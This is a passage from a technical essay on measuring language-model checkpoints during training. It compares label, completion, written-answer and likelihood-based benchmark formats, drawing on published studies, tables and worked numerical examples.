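Two formats can test different abilities even when the questions are the same. A model that answers by label has to connect an option to its letter. A model that writes a solution has to get every step right, while one that chooses from a list can sometimes find the right option without understanding the question. Training data may also prepare a model better for one format than for another. Each of these differences affects the two curves differently, so the way the curves diverge can help identify the cause.

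### Learning to pick a letter

A model that answers by label must work out which option is right and then find its letter. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson and Wingate (2022) called matching options to letters "symbol binding". A model that can do this gives the same answer whatever the order of the options, as people generally do. Robinson and Wingate suggest that training on code helps, because programs also use names and positions to refer to values.

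*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that requires almost nothing except symbol binding, which is matching an answer to its letter. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. All the finished models in the study answered perfectly when they could write the colour. When checkpoints of Olmo 0724 7B had to answer with the letter, accuracy rose from close to 25% to close to 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, even though some of the later checkpoints still did poorly on harder benchmarks.

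The skill seems to depend on a small part of the network. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran a fine-tuned version of the model on two versions of a question, with the right option in a different position in each. They then copied internal values from one run into the other. Replacing the output of layer 24 of 32 was enough to change which letter the model chose. A single attention head in that layer, a component that moves information between positions in the text, produced most of this effect. If the skill depends on so few components, it may develop quickly, although the study did not trace when this head formed.

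Suppose a model can identify the right one of four options on a share k of the questions. If it matches options to their letter labels on a share b of the questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy by label is b × k + (1 − b) × 25%.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right option identified (k) | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| Letters matched (b) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
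| Accuracy by label | 25% | 25% | 26.5% | 43% | 50% |

The model's knowledge, k, grows by 5 points at every checkpoint. The label score hardly moves at first and then jumps by 16.5 points, more than three times the gain in k. The correlation between k and the label score is still 0.91 over the five checkpoints. A high correlation over a full run therefore does not rule out a long stretch in which the label format is useless for tracking progress.

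Accuracy can also level off before the model has finished learning the skill. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the Olmo model already ranked the right letter first, but only by a small margin, which grew considerably with further training. A score based on the probability of the right letter would therefore keep rising after accuracy had leveled off.

The completion format does not require the model to answer with a letter, so scores can rise earlier in training, but they may also level off earlier. Gu and colleagues found that OLMo-7B-0424 could not answer MMLU by letter until about 400 billion tokens, but its completion score was already improving before then. Later the label score overtook the completion score, which levelled off. The 15 finished models in the study follow a similar pattern on ARC-Challenge. The eight weakest scored close to chance by label but above chance by completion,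 whereas Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% by label and only 69.0% by completion.

Completion scores level off partly because the prompt doesn't include the answer options. *Fine-Tune on the Format First* (Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about Adam, whose model has overfitted the data, where the correct option is "disheartened". The model being tested may assign probability to "disappointed", which means nearly the same but is not an option. That leaves less probability for "disheartened", and a common but wrong option such as "bored" can score higher. This problem, called surface form competition, can persist even when the model understands the sentence perfectly.

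### Fine-tuning on the format first

Bunn and colleagues tried to remove the letter-picking problem by teaching every checkpoint the label format before testing it. They used ten checkpoints of OLMo-1B, spaced 40,000 steps apart. They briefly trained each checkpoint on 32,000 multiple-choice questions, half from the science dataset SciQ and half from SWAG, a test of everyday reasoning. They then tested it in the label format on up to 1,000 questions from each of several other benchmarks. The table gives the last checkpoint's accuracy in per cent.

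| Benchmark | Guessing | By label | By completion | By label after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 25.0 | 24.7 | 46.1 | 57.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0 | 20.9 | 33.9 | 49.0 |
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 24.6 | 39.8 | 51.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 25.0 | 27.5 | 22.5 | 37.6 |
| PIQA | 50.0 | 51.6 | 73.4 | 62.4 |
| SocialIQA | 33.3 | 33.6 | 41.0 | 53.7 |

Without fine-tuning, the label format gave almost no information about this model, even at the last checkpoint. Adding three solved examples to the prompt did not help. On ARC-Easy and SocialIQA, accuracy after fine-tuning rose steadily over the ten checkpoints, while the other methods gave flat or noisy curves.

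Bunn and colleagues write that fine-tuning consistently gave higher scores than the alternatives, but completion was 11 points better on PIQA. Their comparison also puts completion at a disadvantage because they did not normalise for length. Gu and colleagues normalised where it helped and put five examples in the prompt. Using completion, they measured 68.3% for OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy and 65.2% on HellaSwag, both higher than Bunn and colleagues' scores after fine-tuning. The model Gu and colleagues tested had probably trained for longer, so the two studies are not directly comparable, but better prompts and normalisation might close much of the gap between completion and fine-tuning.

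The choice of practice questions also affects the result. After fine-tuning on SWAG alone, the model scored 67% on a four-option version of the colour test and 35.3% on ARC-Easy. After fine-tuning on SciQ alone, it scored 100% and 58.3% on the same two tests. A low score can therefore mean that the fine-tuning failed to teach the format. Fine-tuning can also raise a score by teaching some of the subject, since SciQ and ARC-Easy both cover science. Bunn and colleagues did not compare any of these scores with written answers, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning on the format makes the label score a better substitute for them.

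### Answers that need every step to be right

A written solution can fail because of one mistake. If a problem has ten steps and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem with probability p¹⁰.

| Success per step | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer correct | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

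Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than 3 points to the written score, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 49 points. A cheap format that measured p directly would at first show steady progress while the written score stayed close to zero. Later, the written score would rise fastest when the cheap score had little room to rise.

For the five values from 0.5 to 0.9, the Pearson correlation between p and p¹⁰ is 0.86 and the Spearman correlation is 1. In practice the rank correlation would also be lower, because a test can't measure small values of p¹⁰ precisely. With 200 questions, a checkpoint with p = 0.5 solves 0.2 on average and one with p = 0.6 solves 1.2, so the better checkpoint may easily score no higher than the worse one.

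Real benchmarks have smoother curves because their problems differ in length. If half the problems have two steps and the other half have ten, the model solves 18% of them at p = 0.6, 37% at p = 0.8 and 58% at p = 0.9. Steps are also not independent, since one error can make the next more likely, and some models notice and correct their mistakes. The formula therefore describes the shape of the curve only roughly and cannot predict when scores on a particular benchmark will start to rise.

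In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this argument to explain emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. They argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric and would disappear with a smoother one, such as the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

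This explanation does not cover the jump in accuracy when models answer by letter. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared models trained with different amounts of compute and found a sharp rise on the letter format of MMLU even with the Brier score. The completion format gave a smoother curve even with ordinary accuracy. Changing the metric can reveal gradual progress that a strict scoring rule hides, but the letter-format curve stays flat under any metric if the model has not yet learned to match options to letters.

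When models were first trained on similar questions, the jump in scores appeared in smaller models. Without this training, MMLU scores in the label format began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining compute. After training on 64,000 practice questions, they began to rise at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times less. The scores also followed a straight line against the logarithm of compute much more closely, with R² rising from 0.63 to 0.95. These figures come from different models, not checkpoints of one run, but they support the view that the models had useful knowledge before the label format could measure it.

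### Options that give the answer away

Multiple choice can also rise too early. If the distractors are obviously wrong, a model needs only a rough idea of the subject to reject them. Suppose it could write the right answer to a share k of the questions, and finds the right option on the others with probability g. Its multiple-choice score is

k + (1 − k) × g.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
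| Written answers correct (k) | 0% | 0% | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Right option found without knowing the answer (g) | 25% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Multiple-choice score | 25% | 50% | 81% | 92% | 94% |

The multiple-choice score first gains 56 points while the written score gains 5, then gains only 13 while the written score gains 35. When g is constant, each point gained in the written score raises the multiple-choice score by 1 − g points. If the model guesses at random among four options, g is 25% and the increase is 0.75 points. If g is 90%, the increase is only 0.1 points, which noise between checkpoints can easily hide.

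Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how well a model can pick the right answer from the options alone. They fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B to do this without seeing the question, then tested it on the options from questions it had not trained on.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Accuracy from the options alone |
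|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

Adding more options does not necessarily stop a model from answering without seeing the question. MMLU-Pro increased the number of options from four to ten with distractors written by a language model, but Qwen3-4B could answer a slightly larger share of questions from the options alone. The added distractors may share a style that sets them apart from the right answer.

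These percentages show how much information the options contain, but a model in pretraining may use much less of it. Without the fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues also point out that a model that sees both the question and the options need not rely on shortcuts in the options. But a model could gradually learn to use them during a run, which would raise its multiple-choice score without improving its written answers.

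The completion format reduces this problem because the model cannot compare the options with each other. But a badly worded distractor still gets a low probability, whatever the question is. For some benchmarks, Gu and colleagues correct for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability without the question.

Chandak and colleagues also checked whether formats agree on individual questions. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the hardest problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH and measured how well each format agreed with the correctness of the model's written answers. They used Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Multiple choice scored 0.26 and completion 0.07. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the written result, the model had chosen the right option but could not solve the problem in writing. Agreement was at least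 0.97 when a second language model compared the written answers with the reference, even when that second model had only 1.7 billion parameters.

Average scores in the two formats can rise together even when the formats agree poorly on single questions. In the example above, the model gets many questions right only because of the options, yet both averages go up. But when agreement is poor, the multiple-choice score may rise because of questions that the model still cannot answer in writing. Hangya and colleagues found that, within runs, scores with random distractors tracked written-answer scores about as well as scores with plausible distractors did, so easy distractors are not always harmful.

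### Models that have practised the test

A model can be better at a format because it has trained on more examples of it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. It differs from training on the test questions themselves, which is cheating. Developers may include exercises in the pretraining data, rewrite documents as questions and answers, or choose a data mix because models trained on it do well on benchmarks.

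The researchers tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and grouped them by whether they were trained before or after November 2023. At the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The next table compares this gap across formats, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gap by completion | Gap by label | Gap by label after fine-tuning |
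|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

The newer models score much higher than the older ones on all three benchmarks when they answer by label, but the gap is not statistically significant when they answer the same questions by completion. The gap in label scores also disappears once every model has trained on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions. The newer models were therefore probably better at answering by label, and did not necessarily know more.

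To check this explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned older models on the practice questions and compared them with the same models without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, gaps similar to those between old and new models. When both groups were fine-tuned further, the gaps shrank to 0.6 points. GSM8K requires written solutions, so practice can raise scores on an expensive format as well as a cheap one.

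The same effect can occur within a run when developers change the data mix. If they add question-and-answer exercises halfway through, the label score may jump while the completion score continues as before. Such practice may also affect when a model learns to answer with letters. OLMo-7B-0424, which learned to do so partway through training, had instruction data in its pretraining mix. The earlier OLMo-7B still scored better on MMLU by completion than by label at the end of training. The two models differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that developers cannot assume the label format becomes reliable after a fixed number of tokens.

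Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the remedy to 24 benchmarks and 61 models. They fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and ranked the models again. The average Kendall correlation between the rankings from two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average put 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

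Only two of the 24 benchmarks, NQ-Open and GSM8K, require written answers. The average correlation between NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt put GSM8K in the mathematics category with the multiple-choice benchmark MathQA, and the correlation between these two rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Unequal practice therefore seems to account for much of the disagreement between written and multiple-choice tests across models. The rankings also agreed better with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. Their average correlation with it rose from 0.48 to 0.74.

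A later method, from *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), prepares the models with reinforcement learning at test time and does not need training questions. It also brings the models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA closer together.

Neither method makes monitoring easy. Fine-tuning every checkpoint on every benchmark could cost more than the written tests that developers want to avoid. It also changes what the test measures, because a model that scores well after training on thousands of practice questions has the potential to do the task but may not be able to do it without that training. This potential may be what matters when choosing a base model to develop further, but it can mislead developers who want to know whether the current checkpoint writes better answers than the last one.

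### Taking the best format at each checkpoint

Even written tests of the same ability can disagree. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI, describes the training of 801-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 11.8 trillion tokens. The developers tested its checkpoints on the coding benchmark HumanEval with several protocols, each a combination of a prompt and a scoring rule. In one protocol, the model sees three examples and then continues a bare function header and its description. In others, it receives an instruction, with or without the header already filled in, and with three examples or none. Unit tests score the code in every case.

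The protocols gave different scores, and their ranking by score changed between checkpoints. The protocol with the highest score at one checkpoint could fall below another later in training.

The developers solve this by running all available protocols and taking the highest score at each checkpoint. On other benchmarks, the protocols include written answers, with and without examples, and the likelihood of each option. This extends the practice of reporting the better of the label and completion scores, which the OLMo 2 technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), also follows. The rule makes sense for estimating the most a checkpoint can do, because a model that fails with one prompt and succeeds with another does have the ability. *No Second Run* uses the rule for this purpose but compares different models under specified protocols.

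Trends are more difficult to interpret. Suppose five checkpoints have these scores.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By completion | 30 | 36 | 40 | 42 | 43 |
| By label | 25 | 25 | 35 | 60 | 65 |
| Best of both | 30 | 36 | 40 | 60 | 65 |

The best score equals the completion score at the first three checkpoints and the label score at the last two. When it switches, it rises 20 points, from 40 to 60, while the completion score rises 2 points and the label score rises 25. A developer who saw only the last row might conclude learning had suddenly accelerated, although the completion scores suggest it was slowing down.

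The rule can also hide a decline. If the completion score fell from 43 to 35 at the next checkpoint while the label score stayed at 65, the best score would not change. The fall might be harmless, or it might be an early sign of a problem that the label format doesn't detect.

Noise also inflates the best score, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be one that noise has raised. If two protocols have the same true score and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the higher of their two scores is 0.56 points too high on average. With five such protocols, the excess is 1.16 points. This excess shrinks when one protocol is clearly ahead and grows when several are close together, so the best score can rise just because the protocols have converged. The curve of best scores also looks smoother, since the standard deviation of the highest of five such scores is about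 0.67 points.

Bunn and colleagues object to the rule because it doubles the number of tests and mixes changes in format with changes in ability. Developers who already run several protocols can avoid the second problem without running more tests by plotting each protocol separately and marking where the best score switches between them. To measure whether a cheap format follows an expensive one, they should keep both protocols fixed over the whole run, because a change of prompt could also change the correlation.

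## Scoring the likelihood of a reference answer

Reference likelihood takes the least compute of the formats, and it avoids the problems that answer letters and wrong options cause. The evidence on how well it works looks contradictory. Hangya and colleagues found that it tracked written-answer scores poorly within training runs, except on GSM8K, and that on TriviaQA it tended to fall as written answers improved. But Heineman and colleagues found that on most benchmarks, bits-per-byte, which expresses the same likelihood per byte of the answer, was more reliable than the usual score.

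### What the bits-per-byte results measure

Heineman and colleagues scored 30 benchmarks with both the usual measure (accuracy, exact match or pass@1) and the bits-per-byte of the correct answer. They calculated the signal-to-noise ratio of both scores for billion-parameter models. They also ranked the 25 *DataDecide* training recipes using 150-million-parameter models and compared this ranking with the one from the billion-parameter models.

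| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits-per-byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 61.8 | 68.3% | 85.3% |
| SQuAD | 23.8 | 29.0 | 59.7% | 61.7% |
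| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks, with the largest gains in mathematics and code. Models this small solve hardly any problems in those areas, but the probability they give to the correct solution still differs from recipe to recipe.

These figures are probably not evidence that the formats agree, because Heineman and colleagues appear to have ranked the large models by bits-per-byte rather than by their usual scores. Their formula for decision accuracy applies the same score to the small and the large models. Another table in the paper, with all scores in bits-per-byte, has almost identical values: 76.6% for GSM8K, 90.0% for Minerva MATH, 95.3% for MBPP and 95.6% for HumanEval, although it gives the size of the small models as 60 million parameters, not 150 million. The result for Minerva MATH would also be hard to explain if the large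 models were ranked by exact match. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.9, that order is largely chance, and no score of the small models could predict 90% of it.

The experiment shows that a small model's bits-per-byte predicts a larger model's bits-per-byte, but not whether it also predicts written answers. Three invented recipes illustrate the difference.

| Recipe | Small model, bits-per-byte | Large model, bits-per-byte | Large model, written score |
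|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.70 | 12 |
| Q | 0.85 | 0.66 | 10 |
| R | 0.80 | 0.62 | 8 |

Decision accuracy is 100% when the target is the large model's bits-per-byte and 0% when the target is the written score. A measure can also have a high signal-to-noise ratio without testing ability. For example, the share of code in a recipe's training data differs between recipes and never varies between checkpoints, so its ratio would be infinite, but it doesn't test coding ability.

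One part of the study does connect likelihood with ordinary scores. To predict the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters, Heineman and colleagues extrapolated the loss on the correct answers from models with up to about a billion parameters. They then converted this loss L into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve:

U(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

The predicted scores were off by 2.5% of the true value on TriviaQA, 11.9% on Minerva MATH, 23.6% on MBPP and 38.6% on GSM8K. The predictions of bits-per-byte were off by only 1.0% on MBPP and 5.9% on GSM8K. On MBPP, then, an almost exact prediction of the reference programs' likelihood did not lead to an accurate prediction of the coding score, partly because that score is noisy. Percentage errors in bits-per-byte and in the usual scores are also hard to compare. On SQuAD, for example, the error was 27.8% for bits-per-byte and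 only 7.6% for the usual score.

Across models of different sizes, likelihood predicted the written score on TriviaQA with little error, although Hangya and colleagues found a negative correlation on the same benchmark. The negative correlation is therefore unlikely to be inherent to TriviaQA, and may have resulted from how they calculated likelihood or prompted the models.

### How likelihood can fall while written answers improve

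Hangya and colleagues added up the log probabilities of all the correct answers in a benchmark, whereas Heineman and colleagues divided each answer's log probability by its length in bytes. Dividing each answer separately affects correlations because long answers no longer dominate. Dividing the total by the total number of bytes would change nothing about a correlation except its sign, because every checkpoint is scored on the same answers.

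Suppose a benchmark has one answer of 4 bytes and one of 100 bytes. The model's losses on them are 8 and 100 bits at the first checkpoint, and 4 and 110 bits at the second. The total loss rises from 108 to 114 bits, but the average of the two bits-per-byte values falls from 1.5 to 1.05 because it counts the short answer as much as the long one. This could matter for SQuAD and HumanEval, whose answers vary in length. Most TriviaQA answers are a few words long, so length is a less likely explanation there.

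Questions the model cannot answer may be a bigger problem, because log probabilities have no lower bound. Here are two invented checkpoints on a benchmark of 100 questions.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 20 | 40 |
| Bits per correct answer, when known | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| Bits per correct answer, when not known | 10 | 15 |
| Total bits | 820 | 913 |

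The written score doubles, but the total likelihood falls. The second checkpoint is more confident in general, including when it is wrong, so it gives less probability to the right answers it misses. Lowering a right answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in 33,000 makes no practical difference, since the model would not write it in either case, but it reduces the log-likelihood by 5 bits per question. In this example, learning an answer that already had a fair probability raises the log-likelihood by much less.

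Probability can also move to a different wording of the right answer. If a model becomes more likely to begin with "It was Norway", the bare reference "Norway" loses probability, but a scorer that searches the text for the name still accepts the answer. Worked examples in the prompt reduce this problem by showing the model what form the answer should take. In the experiments of Hangya and colleagues, only the GSM8K prompts included such examples, and GSM8K was the only benchmark where likelihood worked well. Heineman and colleagues followed the *OLMES* standard, which uses five examples, where they could. Rescoring the checkpoints of Hangya and colleagues with examples in every prompt would show how much of the conflict comes from the missing examples.

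The opposite error is also possible. Bits-per-byte can improve even though a wrong answer has become more probable than the right one, as with iron and magma in the first example.

### References that include the reasoning

In Hangya and colleagues' experiments, scoring by likelihood worked on GSM8K only when the reference answer included the full solution. Without the intermediate steps, the model has to predict the final number directly from the question, which is a different task from writing a solution.

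Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, tested this on more benchmarks. They compared models with 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, trained on the same data, at intervals of 250 billion tokens up to 3.75 trillion. For each benchmark, they fitted a curve to predict the large model's accuracy or pass@1 from a measurement on the small model. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the large model's score that the curve explains.

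| Benchmark | Small model's usual score | Likelihood of the benchmark's own answer | Likelihood of a reasoning trace | rBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| MATH500 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| HumanEval | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro (science and engineering) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

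The likelihood of the benchmark's own answer works fairly well on the first three benchmarks, whose references are worked solutions or programs, but fails on the three multiple-choice benchmarks, whose references are short. When Koh and colleagues replaced the reference with a reasoning trace, a step-by-step solution written by a stronger model, the failures disappeared. They attribute this to the familiarity of the text, since small models predict continuous prose much better than isolated answers or formatting such as "Final Answer:". The trace lowered the average loss by 74.7% across five benchmarks. The plain probability of the correct answer, without the logarithm, did worst, with an average R² of 0.19.

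The score on a long reference can improve while the model gets worse at the question, because most of the reference's tokens have little to do with solving it. Suppose a solution has 45 tokens of ordinary wording and five decisive ones, such as the numbers in a calculation. At one checkpoint, the loss is 1 bit on each ordinary token, and the model gives each decisive token a probability of 0.8. At the next checkpoint, the loss on each ordinary token is 0.9 bits, and the probability of each decisive token has fallen to 0.7. The total loss falls from 46.6 to 43.1 bits, but the chance of getting all five decisive tokens right drops from 33% to 17%.

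rBridge, the method that Koh and colleagues propose, tries to correct this by giving each token a weight:

weighted loss = −log p(token) × average probability the stronger model gives to the token's letters.

They average over letters because the two models may split text into different tokens, and then rescale the weights to between 0 and 1. They expect the stronger model to assign higher probability to a necessary step than to a stylistic choice. The weights raise average R² over the six benchmarks only from 0.867 to 0.874, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the choice of reference text.

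These values of R² probably overstate the agreement, because both measurements improve during training. The number of training tokens alone might predict the large model's accuracy equally well, but Koh and colleagues did not include it among the six measures they compared with rBridge. They tested the fitted curves on held-out checkpoints, but most of those lie between checkpoints used for fitting.

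In a harder test, Koh and colleagues fitted the curves on models trained on one dataset and applied them to models trained on another. This is close to Prentice's criterion for surrogate endpoints, since the same cheap score should then correspond to the same expensive score whatever the training recipe. From a 1-billion-parameter model, they predicted that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the second dataset would score 8.2% on GSM8K and 52.3% on ARC Challenge, and it scored 8.3% and 51.5%. On CommonsenseQA they predicted 54.3%, but the model scored 44.6%. The relationship held across datasets on some benchmarks and failed on at least one, and a single additional dataset can't show how often it would fail.

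### Token statistics over expert solutions

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give the model an expert's solution, usually written by a stronger model, and record ten statistics at each token from the same forward pass. Suppose the expert's next token is "12", and the model gives "10" a probability of 0.4, "12" a probability of 0.3, and every other token less. The expert's token then has rank 2 and a reciprocal rank of 0.5. It counts as a miss for top-1 accuracy and a hit for top-2, top-3 and top-5 accuracy. The margin, or gap between the probabilities of the top token and the expert's, is 0.1, and the "wrong-confidence" is 0.4. The other two statistics are the usual loss and the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability.

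The method then averages each statistic mₜ over the tokens of the solution with weights wₜ:

Φ = Σₜ mₜwₜ / Σₜ wₜ.

There are eight ways of weighting, for example by how rare a token is or how uncertain the model is at that point. This gives 80 measures in total. Some address the weakness of reference likelihood described above, because the margin grows when a wrong token becomes more likely than the right one.

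Patel and colleagues first ranked 18 finished reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The targets were six hard benchmarks, including competition mathematics (AIME and HMMT) and competitive programming (USACO). They fitted each ranking rule on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two.

| Cheap measure | Average rank correlation with benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary web text | 0.36 |
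| rBridge | 0.33 |
| Best single token measure | 0.54 |
| Combination of three measures | 0.78 |
| Combination of all 80 measures | 0.81 |

rBridge is another measure that agreed with accuracy during training but not across models. In its earlier results, it followed accuracy closely as models trained on one dataset, but it could barely rank by accuracy 18 models from six families with different post-training. The two sets of results also used different benchmarks, so post-training may not be the only reason they differ.

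Patel and colleagues measured the 0.81 on new benchmarks, but mostly on models they had also used to fit the rule. They fitted each rule on a random 60% of the 18 models and tested it on all 18, so it may partly reflect which of these models are strong in general. Testing only on models left out of the fitting would be a stricter check.

### Ranking training recipes

*DataDecide*, by Magnusson and colleagues, provides part of the test missing from the bits-per-byte results. It predicts the accuracy of billion-parameter models, though on multiple choice by completion rather than on written answers. According to Patel and colleagues, it showed that likelihood measures predict the ranking of the recipes with 0.01% of the compute needed to train the large models.

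rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% on the same 25 recipes, using models with fewer than 100 million parameters. Koh and colleagues averaged this figure over two benchmarks, ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA. With the very smallest models, of 3.7 million parameters, completion accuracy was no better than tossing a coin. Overall, rBridge needed between 100 and 733 times less compute than the other measures to reach the same decision accuracy.

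Patel and colleagues got above 85% with about a hundred-thousandth of the large models' compute, using top-5 accuracy weighted by how common each token is. To do as well with ordinary benchmark accuracy, a developer would need more than a tenth of the large models' compute. The 85% is probably somewhat too high, since they tried 80 measures and chose the best after seeing the results. The general finding is still plausible, because a model too small to solve a problem can already be better or worse at following someone else's solution.

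Researchers usually train every recipe with the same settings, while developers tune the settings for their chosen data, which limits all of these comparisons whatever the benchmark format. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a web dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version. At one learning rate, the original gave a small model both lower loss and better benchmark scores. At a slightly higher one, the stricter version did better on both. Loss and accuracy agreed each time, so at one of the two settings both must have ranked the wrong dataset higher. Rankings were more stable at very low learning rates, where the rank correlation between a small model's loss and a tuned larger model's loss rose above 0.95 in a test with 23 recipes.

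### Forecasting over a training run

For monitoring, the most relevant experiments by Patel and colleagues follow one model, Olmo 3 7B, through its training. In the first, they looked for token measures that change predictably over time. For each of six reasoning benchmarks, they fitted the curve

f(t) = a − b × t^(−c)

to a measure's values at successive training steps t. To choose among the 80 measures, they fitted each one on the first half of the early checkpoints and kept the one that best predicted the second half. They then refitted the chosen measure on all checkpoints up to step 350,000 and extrapolated to about four times as much compute. The average error was 3% of the range the measure covered during training. In post-training, over nearly twice the compute, it was 3.8%.

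This shows that the measure's future value is predictable, which is different from predicting the benchmark score. A count of training steps would pass the same test perfectly. As a check, Patel and colleagues correlated the chosen measures with benchmark accuracy over the post-training checkpoints and found an average rank correlation of 0.84. But they had chosen measures that follow a smooth curve that moves in only one direction. If a measure rises at every checkpoint, its rank correlation with accuracy is the same as the training step's. The 0.84 may therefore reflect little more than that accuracy usually rose.

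The second experiment includes the comparison missing here. Patel and colleagues fitted separate curves to predict accuracy from the best token measure, the loss on web text, and the number of training steps. They used checkpoints up to step 80,000 to fit the curves and tested them on the final checkpoint at step 1.4 million. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Token measure | Loss on web text | Number of steps |
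|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| SocialIQA | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Winogrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Average | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The token measure has less than half the average error of the step count, so it seems to contain information about accuracy beyond the general trend. The loss on web text did slightly worse than the step count. Few of the other experiments on cheap formats include a comparison with the step count.

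The advantage is uncertain, though. The token measure beats the step count on seven of the ten benchmarks, which would happen by chance about one time in six if the two were equally good. All ten results come from one training run and one final checkpoint. On OpenBookQA, the token measure was off by 6.9 points while the step count was almost exactly right, although Patel and colleagues write that the token measure is comparable even where another predictor is more accurate. They also used different types of curve for the three predictors, which could account for part of the gap.

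The curves convert a checkpoint's token measure into its accuracy, so the developer apparently still needs the measure's value at the final checkpoint. The method would then estimate an existing checkpoint's score, which is what monitoring requires, rather than forecast a score from early training alone. The ten benchmarks are all multiple choice. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested extrapolating accuracy on hard reasoning benchmarks, where a substitute would save the most compute.

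### From losses to benchmark scores

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes how the team relied on a similar conversion to choose between three training data mixes for a family of models. One mix was heavy on web text, one on mathematics and one on instruction data, which consists of tasks with answers.

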